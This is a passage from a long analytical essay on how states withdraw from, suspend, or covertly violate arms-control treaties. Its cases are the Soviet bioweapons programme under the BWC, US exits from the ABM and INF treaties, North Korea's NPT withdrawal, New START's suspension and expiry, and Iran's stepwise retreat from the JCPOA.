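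The Soviet case may have been close to that second one. When Britain and the United States learned the truth about the Soviet programme, they protested in private. President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta only weeks after Pasechnik's defection and did not mention the subject. He also had to consider the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position at home. Neither Western government withdrew from the convention or threatened to resume production. The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969 partly because it saw little military use for them, so its right to withdraw gave it almost no leverage.

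Helfer's warning that states will cheat if a treaty makes exit too hard doesn't fit this case well, because Article XIII made exit about as easy as any arms treaty does. A shorter notice period would hardly have tempted Moscow to leave. Inspections might have changed Moscow's decision by making the programme either harder to hide or more likely to be exposed. The case supports only the limited lesson that a right to withdraw does not lead a violator to leave openly when cheating in secret has fewer drawbacks. Russia still keeps the records of the decision secret, so the Soviet motives are partly inferred from interviews and later events.

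### What Soviet officials believed about the United States

Some of the people in the programme thought they were keeping up with the Americans. In 1967, when the United States still had germ weapons, a secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match them. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found a reference to the decree in the index of a closed archive. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, but not everyone in Moscow believed him. All the former weapons scientists interviewed for Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history had attended briefings where the KGB, the security service, told them the American programme was continuing. Soviet officials thought the work had moved to universities and private companies.

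American publications added to the suspicion. In 1970 an American army journal ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", which would be engineered to harm only people with certain inherited traits. Zilinskas points out that such an article in the Soviet Union would almost always have had official approval, and that Soviet officers probably assumed the American one did too.

The United States also spread the idea on purpose. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme had survived. The CIA and the White House's National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the messages about germ weapons stopped by mid-year. Garthoff (2000) brought the affair to wider notice in *Polyakov's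 Run*. He identified one channel as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, and raised the possibility that the deception had been "a little too clever".

Historians accept that the deception took place but disagree about its effect, and Leitenberg's view seems to have shifted. In their 2012 history, he and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as Bangor Daily News reported. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, suggests more cautiously that the campaign may have strengthened a belief Soviet officials already held. By 2014, Leitenberg had concluded from his interviews with former officials that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He noted that Soviet spies never found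 a site for the supposed American work, and that the Central Committee papers he had seen never mention the false messages. However, those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence about a decision made in 1971.

The cautious view is the most convincing, because the programme was already four decades old and Smirnov and Ovchinnikov had their own reasons for expanding it. The false messages may have helped them win over doubters.

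Even if the Soviet government sincerely believed that the United States had a hidden programme, that would not explain its own secrecy. Such a programme would have been an "extraordinary event" and ideal grounds for withdrawing from the treaty. The Soviet government was also willing to accuse the United States, and by Leitenberg's account it did so falsely and almost continuously from 1949 to 1988. But a formal notice under Article XIII would have invited questions about Soviet laboratories as well.

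### How defensive work can look like a violation

Soviet scientists often did offensive and defensive research in the same institutes, and some of the defensive work was valuable. Military researchers developed an anthrax vaccine that protected 97 per cent of the sheep they tested it on. As vaccination spread, annual anthrax deaths among Soviet livestock fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960.

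A rival who saw defensive research would find the same cultures and equipment as in a weapons laboratory. Researchers have to infect vaccinated animals with a dangerous strain to test a vaccine, and they need a cloud of germs or a harmless substitute to test a detector. The Soviet defensive programme also studied the damage that an enemy's likely weapons would do. Quantity is a better clue, since nobody needs tons of anthrax for a vaccine trial. But a weapons programme can do its early research with small amounts, and the Soviet reserve plants did not have to make anything until ordered to. Staff can also destroy a suspicious culture quickly when they hear inspectors are coming.

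A visit may fail to reassure even when the host has nothing to hide. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. The conversion had barely begun, so he saw them much as the army had left them, and he complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had ended its programme, but a suspicious visitor could have concluded that it was ready to restart.

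### No agreement on inspections

From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol to add declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The parties have never adopted a replacement. In 2022 they settled for a working group and annual three-day meetings until 2026, the latter according to the UN disarmament office's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). In September 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with effective verification, according to Focus.ua's *Лаврову померещился "бионапад" на РФ*. His proposal would be more credible if Russia opened its three closed institutes.

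Each side accuses the other of violating the convention. In 2005, the Arms Control Association reported, the State Department implied that Russia was using permitted defensive research to hide offensive work. In a more recent compliance report, quoted by the Washington Times (2025), the Biden administration charged that Russia has an offensive programme that "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. The closed institutes and the withdrawn admission make this suspicion reasonable, but they do not show what work is being done inside the institutes.

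Russia's accusations concern US-supported laboratories abroad, above all in Ukraine. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, alleged a network of more than 300 sites but offered no documents, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). In June the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released papers on American funding for laboratories in more than 30 countries and warned that some had studied dangerous viruses with little oversight. Lenta.ru's *Россия заявила о доказательствах нарушения Украиной конвенции о биооружии* (2026) reports that a Russian general, Alexei Rtishchev, then called the papers proof of a Ukrainian violation. But weak oversight is a safety problem and doesn't show that anyone was making weapons. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in LB.ua's *МЗС спростувало чергові маніпуляції про біолабораторії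 в Україні* (2026), replied that these were ordinary public health and veterinary laboratories, and that formal consultations at Russia's request in 2022 had confirmed none of the charges.

Governments have no inspectors to send, so they draw conclusions from the yearly reports that the parties are supposed to exchange on their biological facilities. Nobody can compel a state to send a report or check what it contains. In May 2026 Russia accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* cites Germany's failure to submit its 2026 report, the first it had missed in 40 years, as support for the charge. The missed report is weaker evidence than Japan's refusal to describe its battleships in 1938, because four other NATO members also failed to report and a government can miss a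 deadline for innocent reasons.

Russia repeated its charges against the United States at the UN in October, according to Últimas Noticias' *Demuestran que el Pentágono respaldó el desarrollo de armas biológicas en Ucrania*, a Venezuelan report that largely adopts Moscow's version. Neither country has given notice of withdrawal under Article XIII, and leaving would free them only to make weapons that both deny wanting.

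## Withdrawals from the ABM, non-proliferation and INF treaties

The Soviet Union never used the exit clause in the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States used the same kind of clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003. All three treaties required the departing state to name extraordinary events, and the events the two governments named had little in common.

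| | ABM Treaty | NPT | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who left | United States | North Korea | United States |
| Events cited | Threats from third states and terrorists | A military exercise and biased inspectors | A banned Russian missile |
| Who had broken the treaty | Nobody, according to the notice | North Korea | Russia, which denied it |
| Notice required | Six months | Three months | Six months |
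| What the leaver did next | Installed its first interceptors in 2004 | Tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 | Tested a formerly banned missile 16 days later |

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could defend two sites, a limit later reduced to one. The two governments feared that a country whose missiles might be shot down would build more of them. Article V also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

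By 2001 President George W. Bush wanted to test missile defences. A month before he gave notice of withdrawal, a Justice Department memo, *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Delahunty, 2001), advised that he could suspend only the articles that prevented the tests, with or without Russia's consent. It also mentioned an argument that the treaty had not survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. The memo concerned the president's powers under the American constitution, so it gave Russia no reason to accept either course, and Bush instead withdrew under the treaty's exit clause.

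In its notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, the United States said that hostile states and "non-state entities" were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. It did not accuse Russia of any violation. The missile programmes clearly related to the subject of the treaty, though the threat from terrorists without missiles hardly did. The missile threat was also largely a forecast, since North Korea did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017. The American government could reply that defences take years to develop and that the treaty forbade even the tests.

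Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, finds the stated reasons unpersuasive and points out that the American plans would have violated the treaty. Both explanations are probably partly true. The missile threat was growing, but the American test programme set the deadline.

President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. He proposed cuts in nuclear warheads, which the two countries agreed to in May 2002. On 14 June, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Russian parliament had approved START II on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived. Russia gave up little with this declaration, because START II had never entered into force.

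Ahlström judged soon afterwards that the withdrawal had brought the United States no negative consequences, but that judgement now looks premature. Russia has since developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone and other new delivery systems, which Putin has said are meant to counter American missile defences (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). He may be exaggerating the connection, since Soviet engineers were already working on one of these systems, a gliding warhead, in the 1980s.

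### North Korea's interrupted notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. They came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members use their nuclear plants peacefully, and concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. They asked to see other sites near its reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korea refused. The IAEA's board backed the inspectors, and in March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal.

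North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty cited an American and South Korean military exercise called Team Spirit and the inspectors' "lack of impartiality". On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it during talks with the United States. A 1994 agreement froze its plutonium production. In late 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had to give only the one day of notice left over from 1993.

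Bunn and Timerbaev reject the reasons given for withdrawal as well as the arithmetic. They point out that military exercises had taken place in South Korea many times, and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991. They also doubt that bias among inspectors would relate to the subject of the treaty. That seems too strict, because inspection is central to the NPT. But it is harder to see how a request to visit more sites could endanger a country's supreme interests, unless the country had something to hide there.

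By 2003 North Korea had stronger grounds for withdrawing. President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil", and it said it feared a pre-emptive American attack. But its 1993 notice of withdrawal did not give these reasons, so North Korea could not rely on them and also count the days that had passed in 1993 towards the notice period.

The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but does not mention pausing one. If pausing were allowed, any member could give notice once, suspend it on the last day and keep the right to leave at a day's notice indefinitely. The other parties would lose the warning that the notice period is supposed to give them. As Bunn and Timerbaev concede, however, far more than the required three months have now passed since North Korea's 2003 announcement, so the shortened notice matters much less than it did.

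The members of the NPT have never settled whether North Korea left. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes how officials at treaty conferences kept the country's name plate behind the chair's desk. Displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a member, and throwing it away would have meant accepting the withdrawal.

The UN Security Council also did little to keep North Korea in the non-proliferation treaty. In 1993 it called on North Korea to admit inspectors, but China would not support an order to stay in the treaty. China's opposition prevented action again in 2003. The Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, in response to a North Korean nuclear test rather than the withdrawal.

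### Leaving with what a member has built

Members of the NPT may enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, although both materials can also fuel a bomb. The treaty forbids them to "manufacture" nuclear weapons. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans, 2021) reports that most lawyers read this word narrowly, to mean building a weapon or at most its key parts. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union proposed also banning preparations to manufacture weapons, but the United States rejected the proposal.

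A member can therefore do much of the work towards a bomb lawfully. Suppose a country needs five years to build one from nothing, and four and a half of them go into building and running an enrichment plant. It can do that part openly, with inspectors present, and give notice of withdrawal when its breakout time has fallen to six months. The standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as the country stays in the treaty, so the inspectors have to leave once the withdrawal takes effect.

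North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in roughly this way, except that it had also cheated. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that the IAEA had been monitoring since 1994.

Several governments have proposed ways to stop a state from keeping the advantages of NPT membership after it leaves. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all countries to end nuclear cooperation with any state that left, and to make it destroy or return what it had acquired as a member. Germany wanted such material restricted to peaceful uses, and Luxembourg wanted it to stay under inspection. France argued that a state should remain responsible for violations it committed before leaving. A draft AI treaty would similarly require a departing state to surrender its computer chips.

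A rule requiring a withdrawing state to return nuclear equipment to its foreign suppliers would have done little in North Korea's case, because North Korea had built the Yongbyon reactor and the plant that extracted the plutonium largely by itself.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's inspection department when North Korea withdrew, made a broader proposal in 2020, which Ford describes. Before any other state tried to leave, the Security Council would pass a binding resolution giving the IAEA wider powers in any state found to be breaking its inspection agreement. A departing state's enrichment and reprocessing plants would remain under "irreversible" inspection, and the state could not make weapons from material that had been under inspection. Countries that export nuclear equipment would require the same permanent inspections as a condition of sale.

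Goldschmidt proposed two versions of the trigger. In one, the Council would treat any notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace, which would let it impose binding measures as soon as the withdrawal took effect. In the other, it would do so only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation. The narrower version is fairer to a state with honest reasons to leave, but it would not cover the country in the example above, which built its plant lawfully and so gave inspectors no violation to find.

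The Security Council has gone no further than a resolution of 2009, which "urged" suppliers to require permanent inspections and "encouraged" them to arrange for the return of exports. Ford, who was a senior American non-proliferation official until 2021, blames several groups of states for the lack of progress:

- Iran has threatened to leave the treaty and has an interest in keeping the exit cheap. Ford thinks Saudi Arabia and Turkey may share that interest.
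- Russia and China can veto any Council resolution. Ford argues that they tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies.
- Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, think the NPT already favours the five powers it allows to have nuclear weapons. They do not want to be locked in while those powers keep their arsenals.

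Ford's explanation is plausible, but it reflects his former job. Russia and China did let the Council impose increasingly severe sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, so their tolerance had limits. The United States also weakened its own case by telling the 2005 review conference that withdrawal was a sovereign right.

Ford opposes banning withdrawal entirely. He argues that it would be unfair to change the terms after countries had joined on the understanding that they could withdraw. He also imagines a future in which American alliances have collapsed and Russia or China is about to invade Estonia, Poland or Taiwan. A country in that position might truthfully say that its survival depended on a nuclear weapon. He therefore wants to deter withdrawal in almost every case, especially by states caught cheating, while making sure that no American ally feels the need to leave. He addresses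 his paper to "the like-minded", governments that could act together without waiting for the Security Council. Such a group could refuse to sell reactors to a country that left, but could not give inspectors a legal right to stay there.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001, so neither side had inspectors on the other's territory when the dispute over the 9M729 began.

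In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It gave few details, to protect its intelligence sources, and did not identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. A year later the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, described how Russia had allegedly hidden the violation. The treaty allowed a country to test a ship- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

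Russia said that the missile could fly no more than 480 km. In January 2019 its officers displayed the launcher and the missile's launch tube to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow. The United States and its main allies stayed away, arguing that observers could not determine the missile's range from a static display. They wanted Russia to destroy the missiles and launchers under supervision.

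Russia's most serious counter-charge concerned an American missile-defence base in Romania that uses Mk 41 launchers, a type that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The United States replied that the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. Neither government accepted the other's terms for settling the dispute. Inspecting the 9M729's engine and fuel tank might have narrowed it, but Russia offered a display that it controlled, and the United States had already decided that the missile was illegal.

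Later evidence supports the American charge. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. Another senior Ukrainian official, whom Reuters did not name, counted 23 launches since August, and one of the missiles reportedly flew more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has reason to publicize such a finding, but a missile's wreckage and flight path are much better evidence of its range than a display in a hall.

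On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty as a remedy for what it called Russia's material breach. It also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause. The suspension was valid only if Russia had actually broken the treaty. The withdrawal would probably have stood even if lawyers had rejected the claim of a breach, because the clause required only that the United States decide its supreme interests were in jeopardy. Russia suspended the treaty the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

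The United States had reasons to leave the treaty besides the 9M729. When President Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. On 18 August 2019 the United States fired a cruise missile more than 500 km from a land-based Mk 41 launcher. The test made Russia's complaint about the Romanian base harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that the base had violated the treaty.

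### Russia's conditional pledge on missiles

When Russia suspended the INF Treaty, it promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges in any region until the United States deployed them there. In September 2019 Putin wrote to NATO governments and others proposing that they make the same promise. NATO rejected the proposal as not credible because it believed Russia had already deployed such a missile, the 9M729. Russia maintained that the missile's range was below 500 km, which would put it outside the ban, so it could say that it was keeping its promise.

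The American half of the bargain was much easier to check. The United States usually announces when it sends missiles to an ally, and host governments have to explain the deployment to their voters. Russia could therefore learn from news reports whether its trigger had been met, but NATO had no comparable way to check what Russia was deploying.

In October 2020 Putin tried to answer this objection by offering to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and proposing mutual inspections. Russians would visit the American missile-defence bases in Europe, and Western officials would visit Russian sites in Kaliningrad. NATO again refused. It had good reason to distrust the geographical limit, since Russia could quickly drive a mobile missile back across the Urals. But the inspections would have given NATO a closer look at the 9M729, and it could have explored them without accepting the geographical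 limit.

On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the conditions for the pledge had disappeared and that Russia no longer felt bound by it. The ministry cited American launchers that had arrived in the Philippines in 2024 and plans to station missiles in Germany. The launchers' presence in the Philippines could be confirmed without secret intelligence, but they had been there for more than a year, so they do not explain why Russia acted when it did.

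Russia, like the United States in 2019, prepared for the end of the restriction while it was still formally in place. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and Putin said on 1 August 2025 that the first production system had reached the armed forces. The pledge covered only deployment, so Russia was free to develop and build missiles.

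### New START after suspension and expiry

New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the limits.

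Kommersant's *Гатилов: США усилили модернизацию ядерной триады* reports that Moscow gave two grounds for the suspension, American violations and changed circumstances. The changed circumstances included Ukrainian attacks on Russian strategic air bases, which Russia said involved NATO specialists. These grounds resemble the Vienna Convention's provisions on material breach and changed circumstances, but Putin signed the suspension into law a week after announcing it, without allowing the usual three months for objections.

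New START had a supreme-interests clause with a three-month notice period, but no clause allowing suspension. The United States called Russia's suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures. Russia could have left lawfully by giving three months' notice. By suspending instead, it kept inspectors out at once and could still say it respected the limits. The United States chose not to withdraw in response. Withdrawal would have freed Russia from the limits as well.

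In March 2023 a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia soon clarified that it would still announce launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement. The two countries still use several such Cold War arrangements, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. These make it less likely that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but do not reveal how many warheads the other has deployed.

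In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after New START expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a "good idea" but never formally replied. Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi, which Moscow confirmed and Washington did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

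Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), an article from Russian state media, repeats Moscow's complaint that the United States had exceeded the treaty's limits years earlier, with 101 delivery vehicles too many. Most of these were 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52 bombers that the Americans said they had converted so that they no longer counted. Russia disputed the conversions but announced in 2023 that it would observe the limits anyway. It could therefore declare at any time that its condition for observing them had already been broken, much as an American president could argue that foreign nuclear tests have long since lifted the American ban on testing.

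### Counting warheads without inspectors

Satellite images show missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone. New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, and during some of them inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. Without these inspections, both governments have to rely on intelligence and assumptions about how many warheads each type of missile normally carries.

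The difficulty is clear from an estimate by Hans Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, which appears in Russian in topwar.ru's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*. They put about 892 Russian warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles in March 2026. The total of 1,596 is 46 more than New START allowed, even before adding the bombers, each of which the treaty counted as one warhead. But this 3 per cent excess is much too small to show a violation, because the estimate depends on assumptions about how many warheads each missile carries. The excess would vanish if 46 missiles each carried one warhead fewer than the researchers assumed.

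The researchers also estimate that Russia has 810 strategic warheads in storage. Their total for its strategic forces, about 2,600 warheads, matches a figure the American military published in 2026. The match is of little help, because New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones. Either country could add stored warheads to its missiles, and the other might not notice for some time.

Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, pointed out the day after New START expired that the United States had such a reserve and could use it if the president ordered. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, argued for accepting Russia's offer, warning the Senate that Russia could pull ahead if the United States began a race to load more warheads. The same risk can also make a government want to load its missiles before a rival gets ahead.

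Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, proposes a new treaty based on inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits. Russia's offer was nearly the opposite, since it kept the limits but provided no way to check them. Under Albertson's treaty, both countries could still build weapons, but each would have less reason to do so out of a mistaken fear of the other. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States, Russia and China, which it thinks China might accept, but warns that the limit could become unstable without formal verification.

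### Where matters stood in late 2026

By early December 2026 neither Russia nor the United States had announced that it had exceeded the old limits, but they had not agreed to keep them. On 1 October Putin said that Russia was willing to negotiate but had received no answer to its proposals, according to Vedomosti's *Путин: Россия готова возобновить диалог по стратегическим вооружениям*. He added that the United States, not Russia, had left the agreements that restrained the arms race, a claim that leaves out Russia's suspension of New START. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that in November Russia and its military allies expressed regret that the offer to preserve the limits had failed.

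The American government still wants any new agreement to include China, while China says the two countries with the largest arsenals must make cuts first. Officials from the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT met in New York in early October, but none of their governments has described the talks, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

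Putin said the declaration from the Shenzhen summit of 19 November, which promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, The Korea Times reported. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant. A week after the summit, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков: Россия, США и Китай продолжат диалог по снижению ядерных рисков*.

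Putin originally offered one year, which will end on 5 February 2027. Lavrov's version of the promise had no end date, and Russia has not said which version it will follow.

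## The Iran nuclear deal and resumption in announced steps

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal broke down much more openly than New START did. Iran justified resuming restricted work by citing the return of American sanctions, which President Trump had announced publicly. For the first 21 months after Iran began resuming the work, inspectors measured it and reported the figures.

Iran made the deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, accepting limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels both reactors and bombs. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of it, most power reactors need less than 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. In the agreed text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran promised that for 15 years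 it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. For ten years it would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, at its main plant at Natanz. It would not enrich uranium at Fordow, an underground plant.

### What the text allowed

The deal had no withdrawal article, but it described when a participant could stop carrying out its commitments. The United States later called the deal a "non-binding political arrangement" in a letter that the United Nations (2020) published.

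In paragraph 26, the United States agreed not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted. According to the same paragraph, Iran "has stated" that it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". With this wording, the other governments recorded Iran's position without quite endorsing it.

Under paragraph 36, a government with a complaint had to take it to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers could then spend another 15 days on it, and either side could ask a three-member board for a non-binding opinion. If the commission still found no solution after 5 more days, about five weeks into the process, the complaining government could decide for itself that it faced "significant non-performance" and stop carrying out some or all of its commitments. Nothing required the suspension to be proportionate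 to the breach.

The complaining government could also notify the UN Security Council. Normally Russia or China could have protected Iran from sanctions with a veto. Under paragraph 37 and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, however, the Council would vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, and six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again if it did not agree to do so within 30 days. Diplomats called this "snapback". The Carnegie Endowment (2015) counted it as a strength that any one permanent member could in effect bring the sanctions back, but noted the drawback that Iran had said it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its commitments. A government could therefore use snapback to punish a violation, but would probably lose the deal by doing so. The power was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

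### Five steps under inspection

Trump took the United States out of the deal, known as the JCPOA, on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the nuclear limits for another year. Its Supreme National Security Council then invoked paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal in *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019), and Iran stopped observing the caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and of heavy water, which some reactors use. The council gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil trade and banking links, and promised to resume "the same amount of suspended commitments" whenever they met Iran's demands. President Hassan Rouhani, quoted by the United States Institute of Peace, called the step surgery "to save the JCPOA, not to end it".

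Nobody disputed that the American sanctions had returned, but Iran's condition for reversing its steps was much vaguer. Its statement did not specify how much oil Iran had to sell or which banks had to deal with it. Iran was also making this demand of governments that could not lift the American sanctions. The European parties rejected "any ultimatums" and said they would keep judging Iran by its nuclear commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Breach Nuclear Deal*.

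On 1 July 2019 the IAEA's *July 2019 Board Report* put Iran's stock at 205.0 kg of uranium. This was the first measured excess, 2.2 kg over the limit of 202.8 kg, the amount contained in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride. On 7 July Iran told the agency that it would enrich uranium to as much as 5 per cent. The next day, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), online monitors at Natanz confirmed that enrichment had passed the 3.67 per cent limit.

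In September Rouhani ended the limits on centrifuge research. Within days inspectors had counted the new centrifuges at Natanz, including 30 advanced IR-6 machines, and found that Iran was not yet running uranium through them (IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report*). In November Iran asked inspectors to come to Fordow the next day, and they confirmed that staff had connected a cylinder of uranium gas to the centrifuges (IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report*). Iran began enriching uranium there three days later.

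Iran announced its fifth step on 5 January 2020. In *I.R. of Iran's Fifth Step Statement on JCPOA Commitments Reduction* (2020), the government said it would observe no limit on the number of centrifuges but would keep cooperating with the IAEA, and was ready to return to its commitments if it regained the benefits of the deal. The foreign minister, Javad Zarif, wrote that "all 5 steps are reversible" (Iran Watch, *Zarif*).

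Iran used these freedoms unevenly. The energy newsletter MEES reported that Iran held 1,021 kg of enriched uranium by March 2020, about five times the cap. But in February 2021, more than a year after the fifth step, the main plant at Natanz was still running exactly 5,060 of the old centrifuges, along with 348 better ones.

Britain, France and Germany began the paragraph 36 procedure against Iran on 14 January 2020, reportedly to save the deal, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*. The United States wanted to end the deal, and in August 2020 it tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions, an episode covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The United States argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, although it had left the deal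 two years earlier. The remaining participants rejected this argument, and the sanctions did not return.

### How inspectors lost track

In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring larger steps. On 4 January 2021 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent at Fordow, and inspectors confirmed it the same day. On 23 February Iran stopped all the monitoring that the deal had added to its ordinary inspection agreement under the NPT. Tasnim's *IAEA Notified of Iran’s Decision on Additional Protocol* reports that Iran's envoy again cited paragraphs 26 and 36 as justification. The Crisis Group noted that the envoy also said Iran would resume the measures if the United States effectively lifted its sanctions.

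The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had warned Iran that the agency might be unable "to recover the knowledge necessary" to resume its role later (IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021)). As a stopgap, the two sides agreed to leave the cameras running while Iran kept the recordings under seal. The IAEA would get the recordings if Iran returned to the deal.

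| Period | Enrichment plants and uranium stocks | Workshops that make centrifuge parts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Daily access on request, with online monitors | Continuous monitoring |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Regular inspections | Cameras, with the recordings sealed in Iran |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Regular inspections | No access for inspectors, and few or no cameras |
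| Since June 2025 | None | None |

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, after an attack on the power supply at Natanz. Nuclear Engineering International reported that many suspected Israel. Inspectors could still visit the plant, and on 17 April they confirmed that production had begun (IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021)). They knew far less about the workshops. An incident at one of them in June 2021 damaged the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data, and the agency could not be sure whether the workshop had operated between then and December, when new cameras arrived.

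In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA's 27 extra cameras removed. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency could still have checked Iran's declarations after a gap of three to four weeks. USIP's *Part 3* reports that Grossi said a longer gap would be a "fatal blow" to reviving the deal. The gap lasted much longer, so even if Iran had then returned to every limit, nobody could have been confident that it had declared all the centrifuges it had built since February 2021.

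### The strikes and the return of sanctions

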